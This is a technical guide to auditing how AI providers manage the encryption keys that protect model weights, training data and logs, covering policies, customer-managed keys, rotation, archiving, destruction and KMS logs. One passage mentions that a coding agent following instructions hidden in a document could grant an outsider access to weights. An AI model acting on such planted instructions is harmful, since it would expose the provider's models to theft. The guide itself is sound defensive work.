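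Auditors also need to check that the export from the KMS is complete. On AWS, a key belongs to one account and normally to one region, so a list from one region omits keys in other regions. The auditor can get the company's full list of cloud accounts from its billing records and repeat the export for each account and region. For lists of who can change a model, the Cloud Security Alliance recommends that auditors review the logic of the script that generates the list. The same check makes sense here, because a script that selects keys tagged "model" will miss any untagged key.

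Reconciling the lists is a good way to find careless mistakes, but it is much less effective against an employee who copies a checkpoint to a private cloud account, since that copy would be on none of the lists. Agreement between the lists also means little if one team produces all of them from the same database.

### One purpose per key

Under CEK-11, each key has a single purpose. The auditor looks for a document that maps each key to its function and for KMS tags that record its purpose. Deployment tools should reject a configuration in which a key has conflicting purposes or none. Under the guidelines, for example, the provider's controls should prevent the same key from both signing models and encrypting their outputs.

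They don't define how narrow a purpose must be. A provider with one key for everything could argue that the key's single purpose is to protect model data. The Cloud Security Alliance's implementation guidelines mostly close this loophole by recommending unique keys for distinct tasks, such as encrypting training datasets, securing responses and isolating model files. A practical test is whether the same people and programs need everything the key protects. If they don't, the provider should use separate keys.

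Suppose a provider has 40 checkpoints, 12 collections of training prompts and 365 daily batches of inference logs, each with its own data key, and wraps all the data keys under a single key. The serving system, the fine-tuning system and a log-analysis tool that looks for abuse each need to decrypt some of this material, so all three have permission to unwrap with the shared key. A thief who finds the log-analysis tool's credential in a configuration file can then get the KMS to unwrap any of the 417 data keys.

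The thief still needs the encrypted checkpoint and its wrapped data key, and the log-analysis tool may not have permission to read the storage that holds them. If storage permissions are tight, they prevent the theft even though the key is shared. But encryption is partly meant to protect the checkpoints when those permissions fail, for example when someone makes a storage folder public by mistake. A shared key removes that protection against anyone who has any of the three credentials.

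The provider could replace the shared key with four: one for the two production checkpoints, one for the 38 research checkpoints, one for training prompts and one for logs. The table shows what each stolen credential could then decrypt.

| Stolen credential | With one shared key | With four keys |
|---|---|---|
| Serving system | All 417 files | 2 production checkpoints |
| Fine-tuning system | All 417 files | 38 research checkpoints and 12 prompt collections |
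| Log-analysis tool | All 417 files | 365 log batches |

The serving system also writes the logs, but it doesn't need to read old ones. A KMS has separate permissions for wrapping and unwrapping, so the provider can let the serving system wrap data keys with the log key without letting it unwrap them. A thief with the serving credential could then add false log entries but couldn't read last month's conversations. A thief who took over the serving machines could still read new conversations, because they pass through the machines' memory in readable form.

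The log-analysis credential still opens a year of conversations. The provider could create a new log key each month and let the tool use only the current one, which would limit the thief to about 30 batches. Live systems should not be able to use the archived keys for older batches. The fine-tuning credential is harder to narrow because the job needs both the starting weights and the prompts. Short-lived credentials, each limited to the files for one job, would help more than splitting the keys further.

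Moving to the new keys takes little work because the provider rewraps the 417 data keys instead of re-encrypting the files. It must also withdraw permissions on the old shared key, since old backups will still contain data keys wrapped under it. If a thief may already have unwrapped some data keys, rewrapping isn't enough and the provider has to re-encrypt the files.

An auditor who only counted keys could miss that the provider lets every program use every key. If all three programs could unwrap with all four keys, each stolen credential would open as much as before.

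### Who may administer a key and who may use it

CEK-02 requires the provider to define and assign responsibility for keys. Two principles guide the assignment. Least privilege means each person or program has only the permissions its job requires. Separation of duties means dividing a sensitive task so that no one can complete it alone.

Using a wrapping key means wrapping and unwrapping data keys with it, while administering it means changing its permissions, disabling it or scheduling its deletion. The serving system has no reason to change a key's permissions, and the administrators who do have no reason to decrypt a checkpoint.

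Someone who can both administer the key and use it could decrypt the weights, let an outside account use the key, and then disable it so that the company could no longer load its own model. A thief would need only that one login to do the same. If the provider separates the two roles, a thief with an administrator's login can cause an outage but can't immediately read anything. A thief with the serving credential can unwrap data keys but can't give anyone else permission to do so.

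The word "immediately" is needed because an administrator who can change the permissions can add herself to the list of people who may decrypt. If she can do so alone, separating the two roles only delays her by a minute and leaves a log entry. To stop her from doing it alone, the provider has to configure its systems so that a second person must approve any change to the permissions before it takes effect.

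The checks under CEK-02 require only that the provider separate model developers, infrastructure administrators and the people who manage keys. A company could comply even if any member of the key-management team could quietly grant himself access to the weights. The Cloud Security Alliance mentions multi-party approval "where required" for activating a new key, and separation of duties for suspending one. Changing who may decrypt production weights is usually more dangerous than either, so an auditor should add a test for it.

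The guidelines also require backups for the people who handle keys, which is in tension with least privilege. If a two-person rule has exactly two administrators, no change can be approved while either is away. Having four administrators, any two of whom can approve a change, is a reasonable compromise for most companies. A bribed or coerced administrator still can't act alone, and changes are blocked only if three administrators are unavailable at once.

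### A policy for a weights key

A key policy is a set of rules that the KMS applies to every request involving a key. Providers write these rules in code, but a policy for the key that protects production weights might read like this in plain words:

1. The release pipeline may wrap data keys with this key. It may not unwrap them.
2. The serving system may unwrap a data key only if the key's label names the model version that the system is deploying.
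3. No member of staff may wrap or unwrap data keys, except under rule 5.
4. Four key officers may disable this key or propose a change to this policy. A change takes effect only when a second officer approves it.
5. During an outage, two key officers may together allow one named engineer to unwrap the data key of one named checkpoint. The permission expires after four hours.
6. Every automated agent has its own account. It may read the inventory entry for this key and draft changes to this policy. It may not wrap, unwrap, approve a change or disable the key.
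7. Auditors may read this policy, the list of permissions and the log of requests.
8. The KMS refuses all other requests, including those from the general administrators of the cloud account.

AWS and some other services let a program attach the label in rule 2 when it wraps a data key. The KMS then unwraps that key only if the request includes the same label. The provider could tighten the rule further by requiring the serving machine to prove what hardware and software it is running. In the earlier example, six engineers kept emergency access from March to July. Under rule 5, that access would have ended the same day.

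Automated agents need their own rule because a coding agent often works with the permissions of the engineer who started it. Anthropic's *Set up CMEK with AWS KMS* explains how customers can have Anthropic encrypt their stored data under a key in their own AWS account (a customer-managed encryption key, or CMEK), and includes the option of letting Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, do the setup. An agent that did the whole job would need permission to create keys and set their policies, as a human administrator does. The risk is small for a new key that doesn't protect anything yet, but if the key already protects model weights, an agent that made a mistake or followed instructions hidden in a document could use the same permission to let an outsider decrypt them.

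Ordinary automation needs the same scrutiny. The Cloud Security Alliance tells auditors to include training pipelines, evaluation systems, deployment tools and the model registry when they list who or what can change a model.

### Reading the policy and testing it

Anthropic's guide contains a real policy that is short enough to read in full. It has three statements:

- The customer's AWS account may perform every action on the key.
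- A role belonging to Anthropic may encrypt and decrypt with the key, but only if the request carries the customer's organisation ID.
- The same role may read the key's description.

An auditor checks who is authorised by each statement in the key policy, what they can do and under what conditions. Anthropic's role has narrow permissions and can't change the policy, disable the key or delete it. The organisation ID condition also protects customers from one another. All customers authorise the same published role, so without this condition another customer who registered the key's address might be able to get Anthropic's systems to use the key.

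The statement about the customer's own account is much broader. On AWS, it lets the account's administrators grant permissions on the key through the account's ordinary user settings, and those permissions don't appear in the key policy. An auditor who read only the policy would see that one outside role can decrypt, but dozens of the customer's employees might also be able to. Customers have good reason to include the statement, because without it they could lock themselves out of their own key. A provider that leaves it out of a weights policy, as rule 8 above requires, needs a safe way to recover if it loses its key officers' accounts.

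The auditor therefore has to establish effective permissions, meaning what each person and program can do once all the sources of permission are combined. In AWS, these sources include the key policy, the user settings and grants, which are separate permissions attached to a key. AWS's *Encryption of custom models* explains that Amazon Bedrock, Amazon's service for running and fine-tuning models, uses grants on a customer's key and creates narrower ones for individual jobs. Some grants are long-lived and can remain active after everyone has forgotten why they exist.

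Auditors most easily overlook access that comes from permission to act as another account. Suppose the weights policy gives only the serving system permission to unwrap data keys. The auditor also finds two engineers who may log in as the serving system to debug it, one forgotten grant, and 30 developers who can deploy code to the serving machines without review. Including the serving system itself, that makes 34 routes to the weights. The 30 developers have no permission on the key, but their code runs as the serving system, so it could request a data key and send the decrypted weights elsewhere. The provider can largely close this route by requiring a second person to review every deployment.

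After listing the permissions, the auditor attempts some requests that should fail. A careful test on the weights key would go like this:

1. The release pipeline encrypts a harmless test file and wraps its data key with the weights key, using the same kind of label as for a real checkpoint.
2. The serving system asks the KMS to unwrap the test file's data key, and succeeds.
3. A researcher, a key officer, an automated agent and the serving system for a different model each send the same request. The KMS should deny all four.
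4. One key officer tries to change the policy without a second approval, and fails.
5. The auditor finds each refusal in the log, under the right account.

Step 2 is easy to skip, but without it the refusals in step 3 would prove little, because a mistyped key address or a network fault would also make the requests fail. The auditor should also check the reason for each failure, because only an access-denied error shows that the permissions worked. Nobody can test every account, so the best ones to try are those closest to having access, such as the account of an engineer who left the serving team last month.

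Anthropic appears to test its customers' policies in a similar way. Each time it checks a key, four access-denied errors appear in the customer's AWS log, which Anthropic says is expected. The check fails if the customer has removed the organisation ID condition, so it presumably includes requests that a correct policy would refuse. Anthropic says customers can filter these errors out of their logs. The filter should match only those errors, because a thief probing the key would also cause access-denied errors.

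### Keys that the customer controls

The CEK-08 specification requires providers to let customers manage their own data encryption keys. The control's checks, however, require this only if the provider offers key management as part of its service, which would excuse a provider that offers none. Because auditors assess against the specification, they should record the missing feature as a gap.

The customer usually controls a wrapping key, and the provider creates the data keys. OpenAI's *EKM Technical FAQ* describes one such arrangement, called Enterprise Key Management. The customer creates a wrapping key in its own cloud account and gives OpenAI permission to encrypt and decrypt with it. OpenAI uses this key for envelope encryption, so it must ask the customer's key management service (KMS) to unwrap a data key before it can read the stored data. The wrapping key never enters OpenAI's systems.

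OpenAI temporarily keeps readable data keys in memory to avoid contacting the customer's KMS for every message, and rechecks them with the KMS about once an hour. The customer's KMS log will therefore contain far fewer requests than the number of messages its staff sent. The FAQ gives two intervals for how often OpenAI switches to a new data key for new data: every 24 hours in one answer and about every 60 minutes in another. Someone who stole one data key could read up to a day's data at the first interval but only about an hour's at the second, so an auditor should ask to see the actual setting.

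This control mainly lets customers revoke OpenAI's permission to use the key. Within about an hour of revocation, the customer's staff can no longer read or search their old ChatGPT Enterprise conversations or open their custom GPTs. An API customer loses its old batch files, stored responses and fine-tuned models, according to OpenAI. A new key won't restore the old data. OpenAI advises customers to test revocation in a sandbox, because a test in a working environment would make their existing data permanently inaccessible.

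Anthropic's *Customer-managed encryption keys* sets similar terms. Anthropic loses the ability to decrypt the data within about an hour of the customer disabling the key. A customer can't remove or replace a key once it is attached, and the key protects only data written after it takes effect. If the customer deletes the key, Anthropic can't recover the data. Anyone who administers the customer's key, including an intruder or an angry employee, could therefore destroy years of company records by deleting it. The two-person rule for a provider's weights key makes just as much sense for a customer's key.

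AWS's *Providing secure access, usage, and implementation for generative AI model customization* states that Bedrock keeps a finished custom model, such as a fine-tuned one, in storage that AWS controls. The customer's key may be its only direct control over the file. AWS says that if the customer revokes access, Bedrock can't read an imported model encrypted under that key. But a copy already loaded on an accelerator no longer needs the key, so the customer should ask how long a running model keeps serving requests after revocation.

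Customer-managed keys don't hide data from the provider during processing. The model can only answer a prompt it receives in readable form, so readable prompts and answers pass through the provider's memory whoever controls the wrapping key. The customer's key may also not cover some stored data. The June 2026 version of Anthropic's *Customer-managed encryption keys* listed caches, data that Anthropic deletes within 24 hours, audit logs and telemetry as exceptions. When a customer fine-tunes a model on Azure's serverless machines, Microsoft's keys still encrypt the operating system disk.

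A customer's KMS can't tell whether a request to use the key was made so that a user can reopen a conversation or so that one of the provider's employees can read it out of curiosity. A customer-managed key protects well against someone who copies the provider's storage, and it lets the customer cut off access when the contract ends. It protects much less against the provider's own staff during the contract.

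Customers can't always choose to have the provider store nothing. Anthropic requires data retention for some of its models, even when customers reach them through Bedrock or Google Cloud. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* describes an alternative in which the customer keeps the logs in its own storage under its own keys, while Anthropic runs the software that searches them for misuse. Munish Kumar Sharma, chief information security officer of the bank Wells Fargo, said his company had asked for exactly this. The detection software presumably still has to read the logs.

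The large clouds also hold the keys by default in their AI services, according to Google Cloud's *CMEK*, Microsoft's *Azure OpenAI Service encryption of data at rest* and, for conversations stored in Bedrock, AWS's *Session encryption* (2026). Customers who want their own keys have to opt out of this default. Google Cloud also offers customer-managed keys for the isolated environments where AI agents run code, according to *Configure Customer-Managed Encryption Keys (CMEK) for sandboxes*. The table compares what the main providers offered in 2026.

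| Provider | What the customer's key can protect | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Content from ChatGPT Enterprise and the programming interface | No beta or alpha features; keys from Oracle's cloud work only with the programming interface |
| Anthropic | Certain stored data on Claude Platform and Claude Enterprise | Eligible organisations only; the customer can't detach the key |
| AWS (Bedrock) | Custom and imported models, training files, stored sessions | AWS still stores the custom models |
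| Google Cloud | Content on its agent platform, including sandboxes and their snapshots | The customer must switch it on |
| Microsoft (Foundry) | Project files, uploads and evaluation data | Only some regions |

None of these keys protects the provider's base model, which serves many customers at once and stays under the provider's own keys.

The customer also has to know which company stores its data, because this can differ for the same model. Anthropic's *API and data retention* explains that Anthropic handles the data when a customer uses Claude through Anthropic's own interface or Microsoft Foundry. Amazon handles it when the customer uses Amazon Bedrock, and on Google Cloud it depends on which of two versions the customer chose. A bank that uses Claude through both Anthropic and Bedrock therefore needs evidence about keys from both Anthropic and Amazon, because an audit report on one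 doesn't cover the other.

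## Records of a key's life, from creation to archive and destruction

Auditors need the dated records that a provider makes when a key changes state, because the current inventory and list of permissions don't show what happened earlier. In December, for example, neither will include a key that the provider destroyed in June, and a key that looks well protected may have been open to the whole research team in April. *Recommendation for Key Management* (Barker and Barker, 2025), a draft revision of the US standards agency's main guidance on keys, requires a record of every change of state and suggests keeping it in the audit log or the key's metadata.

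The table follows a wrapping key for production checkpoints through the stages in the AI Controls Matrix. Most keys never go through suspension, revocation, compromise or recovery.

| Stage | Record the auditor asks for | What to compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| Generation (CEK-10) | Who or what created the key, when, why and with which algorithm | Certificate of the cryptographic library |
| Activation (CEK-15) | Approval and time of activation | First use in the KMS log, which should come later |
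| Rotation (CEK-12) | Who replaced the key, when and on which systems | Cryptoperiod in the inventory |
| Suspension (CEK-16) | Reason, person responsible, affected model, approval to resume | KMS log for the suspended days |
| Revocation (CEK-13) | Triggering event and time of revocation | Incident report or staff leaving date |
| Deactivation (CEK-17) | Expiry event, key ID and affected model | Last wrap in the KMS log, which should come earlier |
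| Archiving (CEK-18) | Retention date and every request for access | Unwraps with archived keys |
| Compromise (CEK-19) | Time of discovery and a reason for each later decryption | Refused attempts to encrypt |
| Recovery (CEK-20) | Business reason, approval and latest test | List of key backups |
| Destruction (CEK-14) | Key ID, system, method and person responsible | A failed attempt to unwrap |

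The last column is there because the provider writes most of these records itself. An approval dated 1 March has little value as evidence if the KMS log shows that the key wrapped its first data key on 26 February.

### Generation and activation

A bad random number generator can make a 256-bit key easy to guess. If a program derives its keys from the time in whole seconds, an attacker who knows the day a key was created has only 86,400 keys to try. Such a key looks as random as a good one, so the auditor checks the software that generated it. Under CEK-10, the Cloud Security Alliance expects a certified library and a generator that meets an approved standard, such as NIST's SP 800-90A.

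Evidence about the HSM covers only keys the HSM creates, but training machines often generate data keys themselves, so the auditor also has to find out which library the training cluster uses to generate them. The same visit is a good time to search code repositories and model containers for hard-coded keys and to confirm that research systems don't share keys with production.

CEK-15 requires a new key to stay unusable until someone authorises it. This lets a second person check the key's policy, owner and purpose before any checkpoint depends on it. A key that nobody activates should expire.

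Committee approval works for wrapping keys but not for data keys, because a cluster that saves a checkpoint every hour can't wait for a committee to approve each key. Barker and Barker allow a key generated for immediate use to become active at once. The provider can approve the program that creates the data keys instead of each individual key.

### How a provider chooses a cryptoperiod

A symmetric key's cryptoperiod has two parts: the time when the key may encrypt data, and the usually longer time when it may still decrypt it. The 2020 edition of NIST's *Recommendation for Key Management* suggests limiting encryption to two years and allowing decryption for up to three more. It suggests replacing a key after about a day or a week if the key encrypts large volumes of data quickly or wraps very many keys in a short time.

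Barker and Barker explain that these figures mainly reflect the chance of someone getting unauthorised access to the key, which is higher over two years than over one. The time it would take to break the encryption has little effect on them. More copies of the key, higher staff turnover and more sensitive data are all reasons for a shorter period. Good hardware is a reason for a longer one, and so is an error-prone replacement process, because each clumsy manual replacement could expose the key.

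CEK-12 refers to a "calculated" cryptoperiod, but NIST lists factors to consider and gives no formula, so the auditor has to check the provider's reasoning. The auditor can also ask whether the period has ever changed. If the number of copies has doubled since 2024 and half the key officers have left, a provider that still uses its 2024 figure is probably not basing it on those factors.

For stored data, the draft revision instead measures a data key's encryption period by the amount of data encrypted, such as one file, and a storage wrapping key's by the number of keys it wraps. Either key may still be used for decryption for as long as anyone needs the data. The draft gives no figure for how many keys one wrapping key should wrap. If NIST adopts the draft unchanged, auditors will no longer be able to cite the two-year suggestion against a ten-year wrapping key.

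The written agreement between auditor and provider should set both a maximum number of data keys that a key may wrap and a maximum age for that key. The damage from a stolen key depends on how much it can decrypt, but the chance of theft grows with time however many data keys it wraps.

### The limit on AES-GCM

Some algorithms limit how a key can be used. AES-GCM, which Preuß Mattsson, in *Collision Attacks on Galois/Counter Mode (GCM)*, calls the most widely used algorithm of its kind, needs a different number, called a nonce, for every encryption under the same key. If a nonce repeats, an attacker can combine the two encrypted messages to learn about their contents, and may also be able to forge authentication tags.

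Many systems choose a 96-bit nonce at random and rely on repeats being unlikely. Among *q* encryptions there are about *q*²/2 pairs, and each pair matches with probability 1 in 2^96, so the chance of any repeat is roughly

*P* ≈ *q*² / 2^97

NIST sets the maximum at *q* = 2^32, or about 4.3 billion encryptions, where *P* is 2^−33, roughly one in 8.6 billion. NIST's *Pre-Draft Call for Comments* (2025) restates the limit and asks whether to approve variants of the algorithm that would allow many more encryptions. NIST had already decided to revise the standard, but its list of planned changes, such as dropping short authentication tags, doesn't include a higher limit for the existing algorithm.

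A provider that encrypts a billion log records a day, each separately and all under one key, reaches the limit in about 4.3 days. It can easily stay below the limit by creating a new data key every hour, so that each key encrypts about 42 million records, or 1% of the limit. It can also easily do so by collecting records into files of a million and encrypting each file once. It then performs a thousand encryptions a day and would need more than 11,000 years to reach the limit.

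An auditor who finds that a key has exceeded the limit should require a fix, but shouldn't conclude that anyone has read the logs. If the provider had kept the same log key for a whole year, the chance of a repeated nonce would be about one in 1.2 million. The KMS can't supply the count, so the provider has to work it out from the log volume.

A weights key stays far below the limit on operations. If a cluster saves a checkpoint every hour for a year and splits each one into 250 chunks with their own data keys, the wrapping key is used 2.19 million times, or 0.05% of the maximum. The risk of theft should therefore determine the key's cryptoperiod. AES-GCM's length limit does affect checkpoints. It allows at most about 64 GiB per encryption operation, so a one-terabyte checkpoint must be split into at least 15 pieces.

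### Rotating a key and re-encrypting the data

Rotating a wrapping key usually means that the KMS uses a new key for new requests and keeps the old one to unwrap existing data keys. AWS's automatic rotation works this way and leaves the old data keys and the files they encrypt unchanged. A provider can also rewrap the old data keys under the new wrapping key, or go further and re-encrypt the files with new data keys. These three measures have very different effects after a theft.

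| What the thief has | Rotate the wrapping key | Rewrap the data keys | Re-encrypt the files |
|---|---|---|---|
| The wrapping key, but no stored files | Protects new files only | Also protects old files, once no old wrapped data keys remain | Also protects old files, once no old copies remain |
| A data key, but not its encrypted file | No effect | No effect | Protects the file, once no old copies remain |
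| A data key and its encrypted file | No effect | No effect | Too late for that file |

None of these measures stops a thief who has stolen the serving system's login, because the same login will also give access to the new key. The provider has to replace the login first.

Companies tend to avoid re-encryption because of the cost, which Barker and Barker call "painfully high" in some cases, such as very large databases. The cost is probably modest for checkpoints. A machine that processes five gigabytes a second would re-encrypt 310 one-terabyte checkpoints in about 17 hours. Old copies are harder to deal with, because the stolen data key still opens any that remain on a backup tape or a partner's server.

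The Cloud Security Alliance advises providers to automate both rotation and re-encryption, but its CEK-12 checks for auditors cover only rotation. A rotation log can therefore show no missed rotations while every checkpoint from before 2025 still depends on its original keys. To check for this, the auditor picks a few old checkpoints and looks up which version of the wrapping key protects each one.

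### Expiry, suspension and revocation

CEK-17 requires a key to stop working on its expiry date, and the auditor checks that serving systems have lost access to it. The provider must therefore rewrap the data keys of its production checkpoints before that date, or the next server to restart can't load the model. A provider may be tempted to keep using the old key instead, as Microsoft did with a 2016 signing key that intruders used in 2023.

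Suspending a key takes it out of use temporarily, for example while the security team investigates a strange request. Under CEK-16, somebody has to approve both the suspension and the return to service. When a production weights key is suspended, machines that have already loaded the model keep running, but a machine that crashes can't reload it. A provider that hasn't planned for this will hesitate to suspend the key during a real incident, so the auditor can ask when the team last practised a suspension.

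Revocation ends a key's use early and permanently. CEK-13 lists a compromise and the departure of "an entity" from the organisation as reasons to revoke a key. Read literally, the second reason would require new wrapping keys whenever a key officer resigned. Replacing the keys achieves little if they have never left the HSM, because removing the officer's permissions is enough.

Someone who leaves may have copied keys while they had access. If one of the six engineers who kept emergency access until July leaves in August, the provider should therefore check which data keys that engineer unwrapped and re-encrypt the checkpoints those keys protect. The auditor can compare the dates staff left with the dates their access ended.

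### Keys that somebody has stolen

After a wrapping key leaks, the provider still needs it to read its own files. CEK-19 therefore allows the provider to use a compromised key to decrypt old data under tight control. The Cloud Security Alliance expects the provider to keep such keys away from training and serving systems, grant access for limited periods and record a reason for each decryption.

The control's wording also permits encryption with a compromised key "in controlled circumstance", though it is hard to think of a good reason to allow it. The Cloud Security Alliance itself advises providers to block this in every context, and Barker and Barker also forbid it, so the auditor can reasonably insist on the stricter rule.

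Barker and Barker's draft tells organisations to destroy a storage wrapping key immediately if they suspect it has been compromised. This goes too far, because it could make every checkpoint under that key unreadable, and anyone who had stolen the key would still have it. Another passage of the draft allows organisations to suspend a suspect key while they investigate, which is far more sensible.

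A workable sequence is to suspend the key, confirm the theft, re-encrypt the files in an isolated environment and then destroy the key. The provider should set a deadline for destroying the key. Otherwise it can stay "decrypt-only" permanently, leaving the old files exposed to the thief.

### Archived keys

Model providers keep old checkpoints, training prompts and logs, which they can't read without the keys they used at the time. If a customer complains in 2026 about an answer a model gave in 2025, the provider needs the old checkpoint to reproduce it. Old training prompts can show whether a customer's confidential material went into a model. Old logs help to trace an abusive account or answer a legal claim.

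An archived key is a retired key that the provider keeps only to decrypt files encrypted under it. In envelope encryption, the wrapped data keys are stored with the files, so the archive needs to hold only the old wrapping keys, perhaps a few dozen. Each wrapping key may give access to many files, including model checkpoints from before safety training.

Barker and Barker rule out archiving private signing keys. Nobody needs the private key to check an old signature, and a thief could use it to sign a tampered checkpoint as if it were genuine.

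CEK-18 calls for archived keys to be stored in a secure repository with as little access as possible, and its checks require those keys to be encrypted and separate from keys in active use. Barker and Barker add that the archive should have its own encryption key, used for nothing else, and that copies of the archive should be kept in more than one place. The auditor should ask where the archive's key is, because nobody can open the archive if its key is only inside it.

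The separation is meant mainly to protect old material from a break-in at the serving system, which handles requests from the internet all day and needs only the current models.

Automatic rotation can undo this separation. On AWS, the old and new versions of a rotated key share one policy, so an account allowed to unwrap with the new version can also unwrap with all the old ones. A provider could therefore pass every check on rotation without separating its archived keys from its active ones. To prevent this, the provider can rewrap the old data keys under an archive key in a separate cloud account with its own administrators. It can also use the label rule in the earlier sample policy, which limits the serving system to the version it is deploying.

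The Cloud Security Alliance recommends that only model governance and compliance staff have access. They are the right people to approve requests, but they do not need to handle decrypted weights. It is safer for them to authorise an isolated program that unwraps the data key, runs the test and returns only the results.

The provider also needs technical controls, because a written rule won't stop a misconfigured program. An archived key should be usable for unwrapping but not for wrapping. Nobody should be able to export it, copy it or restore it to a live system without authorisation. Many KMSs have no "archived" setting, so the provider has to create that state with permissions. Keeping the key disabled between requests is a good way to do this, because each use then leaves a record of enabling the key and another of unwrapping with it.

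Finally, the provider must regularly check whether it still needs each key. The Cloud Security Alliance suggests reviewing the archive every six months. Teams nearly always say that an old checkpoint might be useful one day, so a simple review tends to leave every key in place. It works better to give each key a destruction date when it enters the archive and require a named owner to justify any extension.

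An auditor can turn these requirements into a checklist.

| Requirement | Evidence to collect | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Complete archive | List of retired keys, matched with old files | A file whose key nobody can find |
| Encrypted, separate storage | Settings of the archive and its own key | Production administrators can open it |
| Approved roles only | Effective permissions on every archived key | The serving account can unwrap |
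| Formal approval | All of the year's access requests | A requester approved their own request |
| Log of requester, time and purpose | KMS log matched with the requests | An unwrap without a request |
| No encryption or serving | Refused test requests to wrap, and to unwrap from the serving account | Either request succeeds |
| No export or copying | Refused test export; log of restored backups | A second copy outside the archive |
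| Periodic review | Last two reviews and resulting destructions | Every key extended, no reasons given |

### One request from start to finish

A hypothetical request shows how the records fit together. A customer has complained about a dangerous answer, so in October 2026 a safety researcher wants to rerun version 2.0 of Model A, which the provider retired in November 2025.

1. The researcher files request 118. It names the checkpoint, the complaint and the time needed, which is eight hours.
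2. The head of model governance and a security officer approve it on 14 October at 09:40.
3. At 10:02 a key officer enables the archived key for one isolated test program. The permission covers only version 2.0 and ends at 18:02.
4. At 10:05 the program asks the KMS to unwrap the checkpoint's data key. It attaches the request number, so that the KMS log also shows the purpose.
5. The program runs the customer's prompts and gives the researcher the answers. The researcher never receives the weights.
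6. The program erases the data key and the decrypted checkpoint. At 18:02 the permission ends and the archived key is disabled again.

The auditor should start with the KMS log and match each unwrap that used an archived key to an approved request. If the log for the year shows nine such unwraps and the provider has eight approved requests, the extra unwrap needs an explanation. An auditor who started from the requests would find eight well-run procedures and miss the extra unwrap.

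The ninth unwrap, at 16:40 on the same day, also has the number 118. It may be harmless, since a program that crashes has to fetch the data key again. In that case, the program's own log should show a crash shortly before 16:40. If the log shows an uninterrupted run, someone may have used a valid approval to take a second copy of the data key.

### Recovering a lost key

Losing a key can be as expensive as having it stolen. If a provider loses the only wrapping key for a finished model and has no other copy of the weights, it may have to train the model again. The provider needs backups of the key, but each backup is another copy that could be stolen. CEK-20 requires the provider to weigh these risks against each other.

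A provider can usually replace a lost signing key or login key with a new one, so it doesn't need a backup. But it can't replace a lost wrapping key for weights if old files depend on that key. Barker and Barker also suggest replacing a lost key that is still in use, where possible, to limit what someone who finds it could read.

Splitting the backup reduces the risks of both loss and theft. Some methods divide a key into five shares so that any three restore it and any two reveal nothing. If each share has a 5% chance of being lost, independently of the others, the chance of losing three or more is about 0.12%, compared with 5% for a single backup. A thief has to steal three shares instead of one backup. The 0.12% figure doesn't hold if all five shares are in the same building, so the auditor should check their locations.

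The auditor should also ask for the record of the latest recovery test. In a good test, the team restores the key to an isolated HSM, unwraps a harmless data key and destroys the restored copy. The record must include the destruction, because otherwise the auditor can't tell whether the test left an extra copy of the key behind.

### Destroying a key to erase data

Destroying a key can erase data that is otherwise hard to delete. One month of old logs may be spread across thousands of disks and backup tapes. If the provider destroys every copy of the key for that month, those logs become unreadable.

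CEK-14 requires secure key destruction and a log of it. Its checks call for destroying keys outside HSMs but "revoking" keys inside them, and another check requires that the revoked keys become unrecoverable. That requirement is essential for erasure, because the data isn't erased if an administrator can reinstate the key. AWS makes customers wait between seven and 30 days before it deletes a wrapping key, and they can cancel in the meantime, so a log entry from the day they schedule the deletion doesn't prove that the key was destroyed.

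Deleting a day's wrapped data key from live storage may not erase that day's logs, because backups of the logs normally include the wrapped key too, and the wrapping key can still decrypt it. To make the backup unreadable, the provider has to destroy the wrapping key, which also erases everything else that depends on it. If the provider uses one wrapping key per month, it can't erase less than a month of logs this way, so destroying the key to delete one user's conversation would also delete everyone else's from that month.

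The wrapping key also has backups. A provider that destroys the key in its KMS but keeps five shares of it in separate safes can still restore it. Barker and Barker advise recording who receives each copy of a key, so that the organisation can later find and destroy them all.

Readable copies can also survive in the memory of serving machines, in crash dumps or in an extract that an analyst saved in a spreadsheet. A model trained on users' conversations may have memorised parts of them.

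An auditor can partly test whether a key was destroyed by restoring a backup in an isolated environment, asking the KMS to unwrap the backup's data key and confirming that the request fails because the wrapping key no longer exists. The auditor can also trace which systems received readable copies and check that they deleted them. Nobody can prove that every data key is gone, so the auditor can conclude only that the provider destroyed every copy it knew of.

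Sometimes the law forbids destruction. In May 2025 Ona Wang, a US magistrate judge handling copyright claims by the New York Times and others against OpenAI, ordered the company to preserve and segregate all output logs that it would otherwise delete. The order covered conversations that users had deleted and data that privacy laws might require OpenAI to erase. OpenAI normally removed deleted chats within 30 days. It said the order affected most ChatGPT users and many API customers, but not ChatGPT Enterprise or customers with a zero-retention agreement.

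An order like this applies to keys even if it doesn't mention them, because encrypted logs can't be read once their keys are destroyed. If a scheduled job deletes each log key after 30 days, the provider would violate the order on the first night unless somebody stopped the job. The provider therefore needs a way to place a hold on particular keys that overrides every expiry and destruction date.

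A legal hold also increases the number of archived keys. OpenAI's duty to save new logs ended on 26 September 2025, but it had to keep the logs it had already saved. Under the same hold, a provider with one log key per day and the same 30-day limit would have gone from keeping 30 keys to about 166. OpenAI said that it stored the preserved data separately and that only a small, audited legal and security team could access it. These restrictions are much like those CEK-18 sets for archived keys, and an auditor can test them in the same way.

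For any legal hold, the auditor asks for the date of the order, the time the provider suspended destruction and the list of keys covered. When the hold ends, the provider has to destroy the keys whose destruction dates passed during the hold. Providers can easily forget this step because courts don't send reminders.

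## Logs of key use and what they can prove

A provider may replace a wrapping key once a year, but its systems can use it thousands of times a day. The KMS log records each request and is the auditor's main evidence of who decrypted what between inspections. This log revealed the ninth unwrap in the archived-key example.

### What one entry contains

AWS's CloudTrail service records the calls that people and programs make to the KMS. AWS's *Decrypt* includes full sample log entries for decryption requests. The table uses the main fields from those samples, with invented values for a serving machine loading version 3.2 of Model A.

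| Field | Invented value | What the auditor learns |
|---|---|---|
| userIdentity | Role "serving", session "ticket-2041" | Which login made the request |
| eventName | Decrypt | What the login asked the KMS to do |
| eventTime | 3 November 2026, 10:00:06 UTC | When |
| sourceIPAddress | 10.0.4.17 | Which machine sent the request |
| keyId | The production weights key | Which wrapping key the KMS used |
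| keyMaterialId | A long identifier | Which version of a rotated key |
| encryptionContext | Model: A, Version: 3.2 | Which data the request concerned |
| errorCode | Absent | The request succeeded |

The entry omits both the wrapped data key and the readable one, which is sensible because a log full of data keys would be a target for thieves. As a result, only the encryption context, a set of labels that the calling program supplies, connects the entry to a particular checkpoint.

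A caller can't change the context labels when it unwraps a key, because they have to match the ones used to wrap it. The weakness is that the training cluster chooses those labels at wrapping. AWS's *Encryption context* describes them as optional, and if a cluster labels every checkpoint "research", nobody can tell one checkpoint from another in the log.

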